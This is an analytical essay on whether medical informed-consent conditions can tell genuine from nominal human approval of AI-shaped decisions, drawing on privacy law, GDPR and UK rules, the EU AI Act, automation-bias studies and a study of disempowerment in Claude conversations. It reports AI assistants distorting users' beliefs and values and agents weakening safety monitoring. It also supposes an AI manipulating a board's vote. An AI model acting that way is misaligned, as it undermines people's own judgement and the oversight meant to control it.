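The simplest test may seem to be whether people are glad afterwards. Thaler and Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, the "as judged by themselves" test. As Pettigrew (2022) restates it in *Nudging for changing selves*, a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no errors of reasoning.

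Pettigrew describes someone who would rather stay childless but knows that most people who adopt come to love the child and would not go back. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would approve afterwards, so the nudge would pass a test based on his own judgment. But he would be judging the nudge by values it had produced. Paul and Sunstein (2025) add in *As Judged by Themselves* that people facing a transformative choice might be happy with either outcome, so the test may not favour either option.

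Pettigrew adapts a darker example from Harman, in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who will not face that risk. If she goes ahead now, she will love the child she has and be glad she did not wait, but that future gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

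Asking people both before and after seems better, though Pettigrew argues that this test fails too. When influence is gradual, it is also hard to find a "before". Asking Ruth the week before the vote would be far too late, because the assistant had changed her priorities by then.

Approving of a result is also different from approving of how it came about. In 1973 Dax Cowart, a 25-year-old former Air Force pilot, suffered severe burns in an accident, as Gerrek (2018) recounts. He asked his doctors to stop treating him, and they refused. Parsi and Winslade, in *Why Dax's Case Still Matters*, consider him clearly competent at the time. He later became a lawyer, married, and found his life acceptable and meaningful, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. But he maintained until his death in 2019 that the doctors should have listened to him. Someone who asked only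 whether he valued his life would have wrongly concluded that he accepted their decision to keep treating him.

Enoch offers a more demanding version of later endorsement. He thinks a person can make a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how it arose and why that is a problem, and then endorsing it anyway for reasons that don't have the same defect. For Ruth, this would mean learning how the assistant had selected its news, hearing the case for public control from people who believed in it, and then deciding whether she still put reliability first. Most of the eBook readers who had chosen to keep a promoted book still kept it after a debriefing. But the chatbot had talked with them only once, and someone who has spent two years with an assistant may need more than an explanation.

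Later regret is no more reliable than later gladness as a sign of whether consent was sound. The board might choose freely and with full information, then regret the contract after an ice storm that nobody could have predicted. It would help to ask members what they regretted, because some will only be complaining that it turned out badly, but an answer like "I don't know why I ever thought that mattered" may be evidence of where the preference came from.

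### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

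The paper's example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by leading her to think the forest is degraded scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above the environment. It might also distort her action if she asks it to write her public comment and sends one that does not express her view.

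Conversations seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one. In severe cases, the AI confirmed delusions or made up information, or the user handed over moral judgement or many decisions to it. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers then searched the moderate and severe cases for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

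| Distortion of | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent for software development. Users usually asked for the answers they got, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to text back. Some sent partners or relatives messages the AI had written and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

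Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average only where there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, which is partly a result of the method, since regret counted as one of the signs. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, these results are what one would expect if the influence often leads users to approve of it.

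Developers also use ratings like these in training. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The model's scores favoured such answers less strongly than users' ratings might suggest, but did not reliably discourage them.

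The empty cell in the table matters most for Ruth. The researchers say that finding no distorted value judgements in the main sample does not show there were none, because they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A person who has fully taken on someone else's priorities sees nothing to complain about, much like the woman in Enoch's example who endorses going hungry. Regret is also weak evidence of distortion. A man who writes "it wasn't me" after his girlfriend leaves him may be right that the message misrepresented him, or he may have meant it until he saw her reply.

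A transcript cannot establish whether a judgement was the user's own, because that requires knowing what she valued earlier and what she would have thought without the AI. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, records that cover many conversations, and randomised trials. Under their definition, deferring to an AI is not in itself a distortion, since a person may have good reasons of her own to defer.

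Transcripts are better evidence about room and resources. Two years of Ruth's conversations would show whether the assistant ever brought up public control without being asked, and how it responded when she did. Board minutes would show what she argued for before she used the assistant. If she had changed her mind since, the lawyers could ask her why. She might describe a winter blackout and a family she had visited, or be able to cite only the assistant's figures.

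## What happened when consent rules were applied to personal data and automated decisions

Before Ruth first used the supplier's assistant, she probably clicked a button to accept its privacy policy. Privacy law treats such clicks as permission to use personal data, so it is an earlier test of how well informed consent works outside medicine. Europe and Britain also have rules about managers and officials who approve a computer's recommendations about other people. Their position is closer to the energy board's than Ruth's is.

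Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* that American privacy law built its idea of consent from tort and contract law, while European privacy law responded to governments that had used personal records to target people during the Second World War. Although privacy law did not copy its idea of consent from medicine, its requirements look much like those for medical consent.

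### Notice-and-choice and express consent

In the United States, a company usually posts a notice about what it does with people's data. The law treats anyone who keeps using the service, or does not opt out, as having consented. Lawyers call this notice-and-choice. In *Murky Consent* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove cites a survey in which only 0.5 percent of bank customers had used their right to opt out. The rest may have been content or may never have seen the notice, and their failure to opt out does not show which.

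Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of her wishes. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The person must know at least who wants the data, which data are wanted and why, and that she can withdraw her consent. She must also be able to agree to each purpose separately.

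Consent is not freely given if the person would suffer for refusing. European regulators therefore rarely accept an employee's consent to her employer's use of her data. They also presume that consent is not free if a company provides a service only to people who agree to uses of their data that the service does not need. The English courts made no such presumption in the cases of Miss T and Mr U.

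The GDPR is much weaker on comprehension; it requires a company to write clearly but not to find out whether anyone has understood. A company may also avoid asking for consent, because the GDPR recognises five other grounds for using personal data, such as needing it to perform a contract.

### Why most privacy consent is a fiction

Solove argues that both systems mostly produce fictional consent, partly because people get so many requests. A patient may agree to surgery a few times in her life, but thousands of organisations use her data. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading all the relevant privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year. The notices they studied averaged 2,514 words, and ten years later the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964.

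Requiring express consent adds to people's burden because they must click to answer every request. They soon click "accept" on cookie banners just to get rid of them. Each request might be reasonable on its own, but people get too many in a day, so improving individual requests does not solve the problem.

Hardly anyone reads the terms they agree to. In one study that Solove cites, one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. In another, making people click "I agree" next to the terms raised readership by only 1 percent. Shorter notices don't seem to help much either. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested privacy notices of varying simplicity and found that simplifying them had essentially no effect on what people understood. Short notices also have to leave out most of what happens to the data.

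In a 2014 Pew survey, 52 percent of respondents wrongly thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. Like the therapeutic misconception, this belief gives people no reason to ask questions.

Solove's third complaint is that people often have no real alternative. They can refuse a company's terms only by doing without the service, and staying off the internet would cut them off from much of social and commercial life. All 122 leading websites in one study reserved the right to change their terms later. Under Miller and Wertheimer's test, a lack of alternatives counts against the consent only if the company unfairly removed them. A torch app works without location data, so a developer who insists on it has created the choice between sharing the data and going without the app.

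Companies also use data in ways that people cannot foresee. The American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant. A shopper who knew that Target recorded her purchases would not have known that they revealed her pregnancy. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he still cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge the risk properly, he would have to question the company's engineers and read its contracts with other firms, then do the same for every other company.

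Pistilli and Trevelin think generative AI makes this worse. Their example is an actor who lets a company use recordings of her voice to narrate audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could also make her voice endorse a politician or give financial advice, and she cannot anticipate everything it might say. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible.

That conclusion seems too strong. On O'Neill's account, the actor consented only to the proposition put to her, so she did not agree to the political endorsement and did not need to foresee it. Her difficulty is holding the company to the limits of what she agreed to. The point about withdrawal is harder to answer. A patient can usually leave a trial, but once developers have trained a model on someone's data, they may be unable to remove the data's influence without retraining the model.

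Privacy consent fails even under Bromwich and Millum's more lenient theory, because having to read privacy policies for 201 hours a year does not give people a fair opportunity to understand them.

Solove does not want governments to decide every use of data instead, because some people want to trade their data for a discount. He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", giving a company only a weak and limited licence. The company would also have to ask properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. One could object that these duties, rather than the consent, would provide nearly all the protection. Still, the idea that doubtful consent should authorise less is useful. For example, a hurried vote by the energy board might be enough to authorise a trial that the city could stop at any time, but not ten years of control.

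### The credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Someone who has consented can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

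The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to explain its data and delete some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but said the weight of each factor was a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

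In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also saw a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated the score, would have no duty to explain it, and the bank might have that duty but would not know how the score was calculated.

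The Court of Justice therefore looked at how lenders behaved, not only at whether a bank employee came last in the process. This is a better test than looking for a signature, but the ruling depends on a finding of fact about how banks used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it draws on it strongly.

People can also agree with a result after checking it carefully. A surgeon may operate on nearly everyone whose scan shows a burst appendix because she has looked at each scan and nearly always agrees with it. Someone who knew only how often she follows the scan could not distinguish her from a surgeon who never looks. That matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether an approval was genuine, though it matters less for OQ, who needed an explanation of her score however carefully the bank had read it.

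Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced an €825 million fine against Uber, whose software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed. According to the regulator, the software acted on its own, so the case does not settle how much a human reviewer has to do.

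### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The old rule banned most significant automated decisions, with exceptions. The new rules generally allow them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

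Article 22A of the new law, set out in *Rights of the data subject*, also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Article does not define "meaningful". It only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics.

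The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fills in the details in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It expects the human reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
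- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer must do this for every decision about a person, before the organisation acts on it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Helping to design the software does not count either, because that happens long before anyone's case comes up. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

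These criteria require more than a signature, but the ICO's example shows how much they leave to judgment. An automated clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late several times, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The example would be more convincing if the manager had also asked the employee why she was late, since the system doesn't record reasons such as a cancelled train.

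Article 22A is law, but the criteria are only the regulator's proposed interpretation of it. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### What reviewers do in practice

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports what the regulator found when it asked employers about automated recruitment tools, which score how well each applicant fits the job. Most employers said the tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The regulator concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

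In the case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score and can read each candidate's answers. He concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator says he has rubber-stamped the red rejections. The same manager can therefore make a real decision about some candidates while merely approving the tool's decision about others. Someone who checked only the people he hired would miss this problem.

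The findings do not include how often managers disagreed with a score or how long they spent on each candidate. But the failure has the same cause as with privacy notices, which is that there is too much to read. Employers buy these tools because they receive more applications than their staff can read, and a manager who read them all would lose most of the time the tool was meant to save.

Experiments can measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists'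 accuracy also fell, from 82 to about 46 percent.

These radiologists were trained to judge the X-rays, had the images in front of them and were completely free to disagree. They would arguably have met the British regulator's criteria, yet they often repeated the errors. Reviewers can evidently take part in every decision and still lose much of their independent judgment.

Override rates, which measure how often reviewers change a system's answer, are harder to interpret. Poland began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. Even careful clerks would have changed little if the software was almost always right. The mammography experiment avoids this uncertainty because the researchers knew which suggestions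 were wrong.

Review times can rule out some kinds of review. A 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors cannot have been judging each case from its file. A long review time would prove much less, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

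### Oversight and manipulation under the EU AI Act

The GDPR and the British rules concern decisions about individuals, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article names explicitly. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

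Most of these duties concern what an overseer could do. A company might build a good override button and train its staff to use it without showing that anyone had thought about a particular case. Being aware of automation bias may not help much either, because a radiologist can know that people trust machines too much and still be unable to tell which suggestions are wrong.

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this, to as late as December 2027 for many of them.

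Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, comes closer to the medical idea of consent. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if people make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 distinguish these techniques from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

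The ban covers effects, so a company cannot escape it just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's choices. But the ban also requires significant harm, which excludes many cases. The chatbots that talked people into sponsored eBooks impaired some of their choices, and the harm was at most a book they didn't enjoy. An AI that tricked the energy board into a good contract might not break the ban either.

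Krook (2025, *Manipulation and the AI Act*) doubts that the AI Act's ban on manipulation will protect people from chatbots that harm them gradually. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but each conversation may seem insignificant, even if months of them reinforce a user's depression. Krook also argues that telling users they are talking to an AI does not prevent such harm, and cites evidence that these labels can increase their trust. His main concern is therapy chatbots, whose users may be ill and isolated, and so more vulnerable than a board member with colleagues and a salary.

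### Which conditions the rules cover

| Rule | Disclosure | Comprehension | Capacity | Voluntariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR consent | Basic facts about the use of data | Clear wording, with no check that people understand | Mainly extra protection for children | Freedom to refuse or withdraw without penalty |
| GDPR Article 22 | Information about the system's logic, for the person affected | No test of the reviewer's understanding | No test | No direct test, though heavy reliance on a score can count |
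| UK "meaningful human involvement" (draft guidance) | Reviewer considers the relevant data | Training in the system's logic and limits | Suitable qualifications | Authority to change the outcome |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Output that overseers can interpret | Ability to understand the system's limits | Ability to oversee the system | Power to override, and awareness of automation bias |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Ban on deceptive techniques | Protection of the ability to make an informed decision | No test | Ban on manipulative techniques, if they cause significant harm |

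The rules on human review are strongest in requiring a reviewer who has the authority to say no, as a patient does, and much weaker on whether the reviewer is free to use it. A manager with 500 applications and one afternoon may have the authority to overrule every score but only enough time to overrule three. A clerk may expect trouble for overruling the software if it turns out to have been right. *Kaimowitz* and *Thorne* both concerned people who formally could have refused, and in each case the court looked at what they stood to lose by refusing.

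Disclosure to the reviewer is also limited. The British regulator wants reviewers to consider the data behind a recommendation, but its criteria do not mention the options the system dropped or who profits if the reviewer agrees. These omissions may be acceptable for a loan or job application, where the choice is usually yes or no, but they are serious when an AI has written the whole proposal.

Most of these rules would not apply to the energy board's vote. Article 22 and its British replacement protect individuals from decisions about them, and a contract to run the grid is not a decision about a particular person. The AI Act treats safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, so Article 14 could govern how engineers supervise the AI once it is running the grid, but it would not govern the board's vote to put it there. Article 5(1)(a) could apply to how the AI presented the contract,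 but only if the AI used manipulative or deceptive techniques and significant harm was at least likely.

The SCHUFA judgment shows the value of examining many decisions together, which medical consent law lacks. A court in a consent case usually examines one conversation between a doctor and a patient. One refused loan would have looked like a banker's decision, and only the pattern across many loans showed that a low score had nearly always led to refusal. The city's lawyers could examine the board's record in the same way. If the members had approved all forty of the AI's earlier proposals, including three that the engineers had shown to be faulty, the lawyers would have good reason to doubt the forty-first approval, even if the minutes read well.

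## Does the medical standard carry over to AI? The argument premise by premise

If the city's lawyers doubted the board's forty-first approval, the supplier could reply that nobody should judge a power contract by a medical standard. The argument for extending that standard to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who approve AI-shaped decisions stand to capable AI systems roughly as patients stand to doctors.
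2. In medicine, disclosure, comprehension, capacity and voluntariness separate consent that authorises treatment from consent that only appears to.
3. Nothing in those four conditions depends on medicine.
4. The conditions can therefore separate genuine from nominal approval of AI-shaped decisions.

### Whether approvers are like patients

Patients and approvers both depend on an adviser who knows more than they do and chooses what to tell them. For this reason, *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) compares conversational AI with doctors, lawyers and investment advisers. A patient cannot easily tell that a costly treatment is useless, and someone who asks an AI for advice may be equally unable to tell whose interests the advice serves.

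Critics may object that AI is a tool, and that using a tool such as a hammer doesn't require informed consent. Erickson replies that a hammer does not offer guidance on every part of a person's life or adapt it to her psychology, and that the companies behind an assistant can have duties even if software cannot. Marks cautions that a doctor bot is not a doctor, and that its users may reasonably expect different things from it. A doctor can lose her licence, and her colleagues may notice her mistakes. But if approvers have less reason to trust an AI than patients have to trust a doctor, they need more information from it, so this difference hardly counts against applying the standard.

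A harder objection is that consent is permission for someone else's act. A patient permits a surgeon to operate on her, but a manager who asks an AI to draft a dismissal letter and then sends it has dismissed the employee herself. She has not permitted the AI to do anything to her, and her position is more like that of a minister who takes advice from officials. "Consent" is therefore the wrong word for her approval, though the four conditions can still help to show whether the decision was really hers.

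The comparison with patients is much closer when the AI or its supplier will act on the approval. The energy board would then be letting another party run the grid, which that party would otherwise have no right to do. Unlike many patients, the board's members are well, can postpone the decision and can hire their own experts, so they can meet the conditions more easily and have less excuse for failing to.

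### Whether the conditions work in medicine

About half the participants in the trials that Tam and colleagues reviewed did not understand randomisation. This could mean that the conditions do not describe how consent works even in hospitals, but it could equally mean that many consents are defective. The conditions may still be a good standard, just as a driving test may be a good test even if half the candidates fail it.

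Doctors and nurses often skip most of the consent process without doing anything wrong, which is more awkward for the argument. A busy nurse who realises that a patient knows nothing about blood tests does not owe him a long explanation of the tiny risks of a clean needle, but she still must not hold him down to take his blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that informed consent may be a bundle of requirements, some stricter than others, and that how much of it applies depends on the case.

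If so, the conditions do not draw a single line between real and nominal consent in medicine, and will not for AI. They can still guide decisions if people know when to apply them strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stricter consent tends to be necessary when an intervention is riskier, has a larger impact, raises controversial questions of value or affects a more private part of the body, and when the practitioner has conflicts of interest and little supervision. All of these factors except the one about the body apply well to AI. If an AI moved an item on the board's agenda, a nod from the chair would be enough. The grid contract is risky and politically contested, and the AI that drafted it would gain control, so the members' consent should meet the conditions in full.

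Consent is also a poor protection against dangers that the person cannot judge. In studies that use anonymised health records, the main risk is a security breach, and few patients could say how likely one is. Asking each patient for consent adds little protection, and they would gain more from secure computers and a democratic decision about the remaining risk. The board's members are similarly poorly placed to judge whether hackers could take over the grid's AI, so the board should have specialists attack the system and report what they find.

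### What consent is for

The four conditions do not mention medicine, but the reasons for them might still be specific to it. Some philosophers base informed consent on people's ownership of their bodies, or on a sense of personal integrity that unwanted touching injures. Gerald Dworkin observed that someone whose architect ignores his wishes can move to another house, but he cannot move out of his body. If these were the only reasons for requiring informed consent, they would give no reason to require it for a power contract.

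Five other purposes could apply outside medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds cases that each of them explains badly.

| Purpose of consent | Why it supports asking the patient | A case it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Patients usually know and care more about their own good than doctors do | A Jehovah's Witness refuses blood that would save her life |
| Autonomy | People should govern their own lives | A patient refuses safe surgery because he has misunderstood it, and doctors still may not force him |
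| Preventing abuse | Consent rules restrain doctors who might deceive, coerce or exploit | A man offers a kidney because his family is coercing him, though the surgeon has done nothing abusive |
| Trust | People who feared unwanted treatment would avoid doctors and research | A doctor secretly gives a drug that nobody could ever trace |
| Non-domination | Nobody should be under another person's arbitrary control | Doctors whom others supervise so closely that they could not mistreat anyone must still ask |

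Each purpose of consent would have different implications for AI. If consent exists for protection, the board's approval matters only while its members catch mistakes. There would be no reason to ask them once an AI reliably made better choices than they did.

Autonomy would still give a reason to require consent, because people are entitled to govern their own lives even if they do it badly. It would also require all four conditions of informed consent, including real understanding. But a board member who votes on the grid is not governing her own life, so we would need a further argument to show that a city's self-government matters in the same way.

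A city that cared only about preventing abuse would require honest disclosure and freedom from pressure, and might be satisfied if board members had a fair opportunity to understand. These rules are relatively easy to enforce because they concern the supplier's conduct. They would not cover a draft that misled the board because of an unknown flaw in the AI.

If the purpose of consent is to secure trust, the city should favour safeguards that residents can see, such as published drafts and open meetings. But a supplier could win the public's trust with a well-staged hearing. Some philosophers argue instead that a doctor should seek consent to honour the trust a patient has already placed in her. That is a better reason, but it would not apply to a supplier the city had never dealt with.

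If the purpose of consent is to prevent domination, the power to withdraw it matters more than the initial agreement. Participants may leave a trial at any time, perhaps because even someone who joined freely should not be at a researcher's mercy afterward. On this view, a ten-year contract with a two-year notice period would be objectionable even if every member fully understood it.

The conditions can be stated without mentioning medicine, but how strictly to apply each one depends on what consent is for. Non-domination seems to be the purpose that best fits public decisions about AI. It applies even when the approvers are not deciding about their own lives, and even when the AI decides better than they would. It would also add a fifth condition, that the approvers keep the power to withdraw their consent.

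Even complete control over what happens may not be enough. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, imagines Mary, who can put up a barrier whenever her husband Ted tries to have sex with her against her will. Nothing can happen that she does not allow, but if she needs the barrier, their marriage is plainly in trouble, because Ted does not treat her refusal as a reason to stop. Healey is writing mainly about close relationships, and a city does not need that kind of relationship with its power supplier. But the city has a practical reason to want an AI that accepts a refusal, because engineers would have to watch constantly if the AI stopped only when they cut its power.

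### A robot that acts only on informed consent

In 2019 a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, sketched a household robot guided by consent. It would act only when it was confident that its owner wanted the action and understood the consequences.

At first the robot sits in the house and does nothing, which needs no permission because it did not put itself there. It has to watch its owner to work out what she consents to, and it relies on prominent warnings on the packaging to have told her that it does this. If it concludes that she does not understand that it is watching her, it may switch itself off. Once she has read the instruction booklet, she can give it commands and allow it to ask what she means by them. If she has agreed to talk about chores, it cannot use the conversation to find out about her private troubles, even if knowing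 about them might make it more helpful.

The robot relies a good deal on inferred consent. If it knows that she likes cream in her coffee, it adds the cream without asking. If it needed explicit consent for everything, she would have to approve each movement of its arms. An explicit yes is not always enough, because someone may have forced her to say it. But explicit consent does reduce misunderstandings, and the robot would need to be more confident that she consents when the matter is more important, so in practice it would ask before doing anything serious.

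This leaves the AI to judge what is serious. In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. A city would be wise to have its own engineers list the actions that need explicit approval, and to keep the AI from changing the list.

Side effects are another difficulty. When a robot walks to a shop to buy bananas, it disturbs the air slightly, which may change which cities hurricanes hit long afterwards. Its owner can consent to the errand without knowing this, because hurricanes would have hit some cities anyway. But the robot would need separate consent if it walked in just the right way to set off a series of storms that wrecked the economy. Roughly, an action needs separate consent if it has a significant, foreseeable effect that the owner would not expect, though the proposal offers no way to measure this.

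Similarly, the energy board's approval would cover the AI switching power between lines from minute to minute. It would not cover preventing blackouts by making summer electricity so expensive that a steelworks closed, if the AI foresaw the closure and the board did not.

The researcher had doubts about the idea. The robot would still have to infer what people believe and want, which is hard because people are not fully rational. Attempts to build machines that learn human values face the same problem. People take pets to the vet against their protests and change babies without permission, but a robot that always waited for consent could not help with either. Asking only the people affected would work for small errands, but an action that changed the whole future might need permission from all of humanity.

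### When the AI can predict the answer

In *Consent across power differentials* (2024), Kumar raises a problem that would remain even if the robot sincerely wanted to respect its owner. Someone with great power over another person can manipulate any sign of that person's consent, perhaps without meaning to. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and say he wants in each situation she could put him in. Suppose he will choose to go to bed if she has put the toys away, and to stay up if she has left them out. She has to do one or the other, so in a sense she chooses his answer for him.

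An AI with enough intelligence, speed and knowledge could be in the same position with adults. If it could predict that the board would approve a summary that began with hospitals and reject one that began with costs, it could not write either summary without knowing how the vote would go. The four conditions do not solve this problem, because people also check them by looking at signs. The AI might also know which explanation would help the members pass the lawyers' quiz.

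Kumar does not claim to have a full solution. Kumar thinks an agreement reached at one meeting is too simple a model, because people need to be able to change their minds and object to things they could not have anticipated. The only true answer may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions together. Kumar also considers the bleaker possibility that people's wishes are not real enough to be what others should respect.

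The objection seems right about any check that the AI can influence. But the babysitter could let the child's parents decide about the toys, and the AI could let the city clerk decide the order of topics. The AI might still predict the vote, but it would not have picked the version of the summary that produced the result. This remedy works only while people can write a competent summary without the AI, so the objection gets stronger as the gap in ability between people and the AI grows.

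OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people in capability. Such a limit would address Kumar's problem more directly than any improvement in how an AI asks for consent. It would also mean giving up some of what a more capable AI could do, and developers would have to keep to the limit while competing with one another.

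### Deciding for other people

The largest difference between medicine and AI-shaped decisions is that patients usually consent for themselves, while approvers often decide for others. Medicine has several ways to authorise something without asking the person at the time, but none quite fits the energy board.

A proxy decides for a patient who cannot decide for herself, but most of the city's residents are capable adults whom nobody has asked. If the residents elected the board, its members are a little like a proxy whom a patient appointed while she was well, except that some residents voted for other candidates.

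Ethics committees review research before anyone joins it. In the United States, they may waive the consent requirement for many studies that involve no more than minimal risk, but they cannot consent to a dangerous study on anyone's behalf. Two committees approved the plans for Louis Smith's brain surgery, but the doctors still needed his signature.

Broad consent may seem more promising, because it lets people authorise future decisions without agreeing to each. Since 2018, American rules have allowed people who give blood in one trial to authorise its use in any future trial. Residents arguably do something similar when they elect a board to look after the power supply. Consent can never be completely specific, but a resident who expected the board to buy transformers and set prices has not obviously agreed to let an AI run the grid.

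A patient can also consent in advance, through a directive that binds her after she loses the ability to decide. But she made that decision for herself, while a ten-year contract would bind people who move to the city next year and children who will have grown up before it ends.

Public policy, however, does not normally need each person's consent. A city can change its traffic rules without asking every driver, even though the change may affect more people's safety than a surgeon does in a lifetime. The board's right to decide for residents comes from the law and from elections, so the lawyers have to ask both whether the members genuinely approved the contract and whether they were entitled to. Entitlement hardly comes up in medicine, because a capable adult is nearly always entitled to decide about her own treatment. An approval that fails the four conditions may be nominal, as the argument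 concludes, but the conclusion needs qualifying because an approval that meets all four could still exceed the board's powers.

People who decide for others are also harder to excuse from the conditions of informed consent. Many bioethicists regard informed consent as a patient's right, not a duty, so she may ask her doctor to spare her the details. Board members have less freedom to decline them, because they would be giving up a protection that belongs to the residents.

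Even patients cannot waive everything. It seems acceptable for a patient to let her doctor decide for her until she asks to take over again, but bioethicists usually object to general consent to whatever the doctor thinks best. Nobody may agree to become a slave, and perhaps nobody should be able to join a trial that she can never leave. In politics, people delegate most decisions to representatives but cannot sign away their right to vote. A person who gave up any of these rights for good could not take it back. By the same reasoning, the board could delegate running the grid, but not its power to end the arrangement.

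### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

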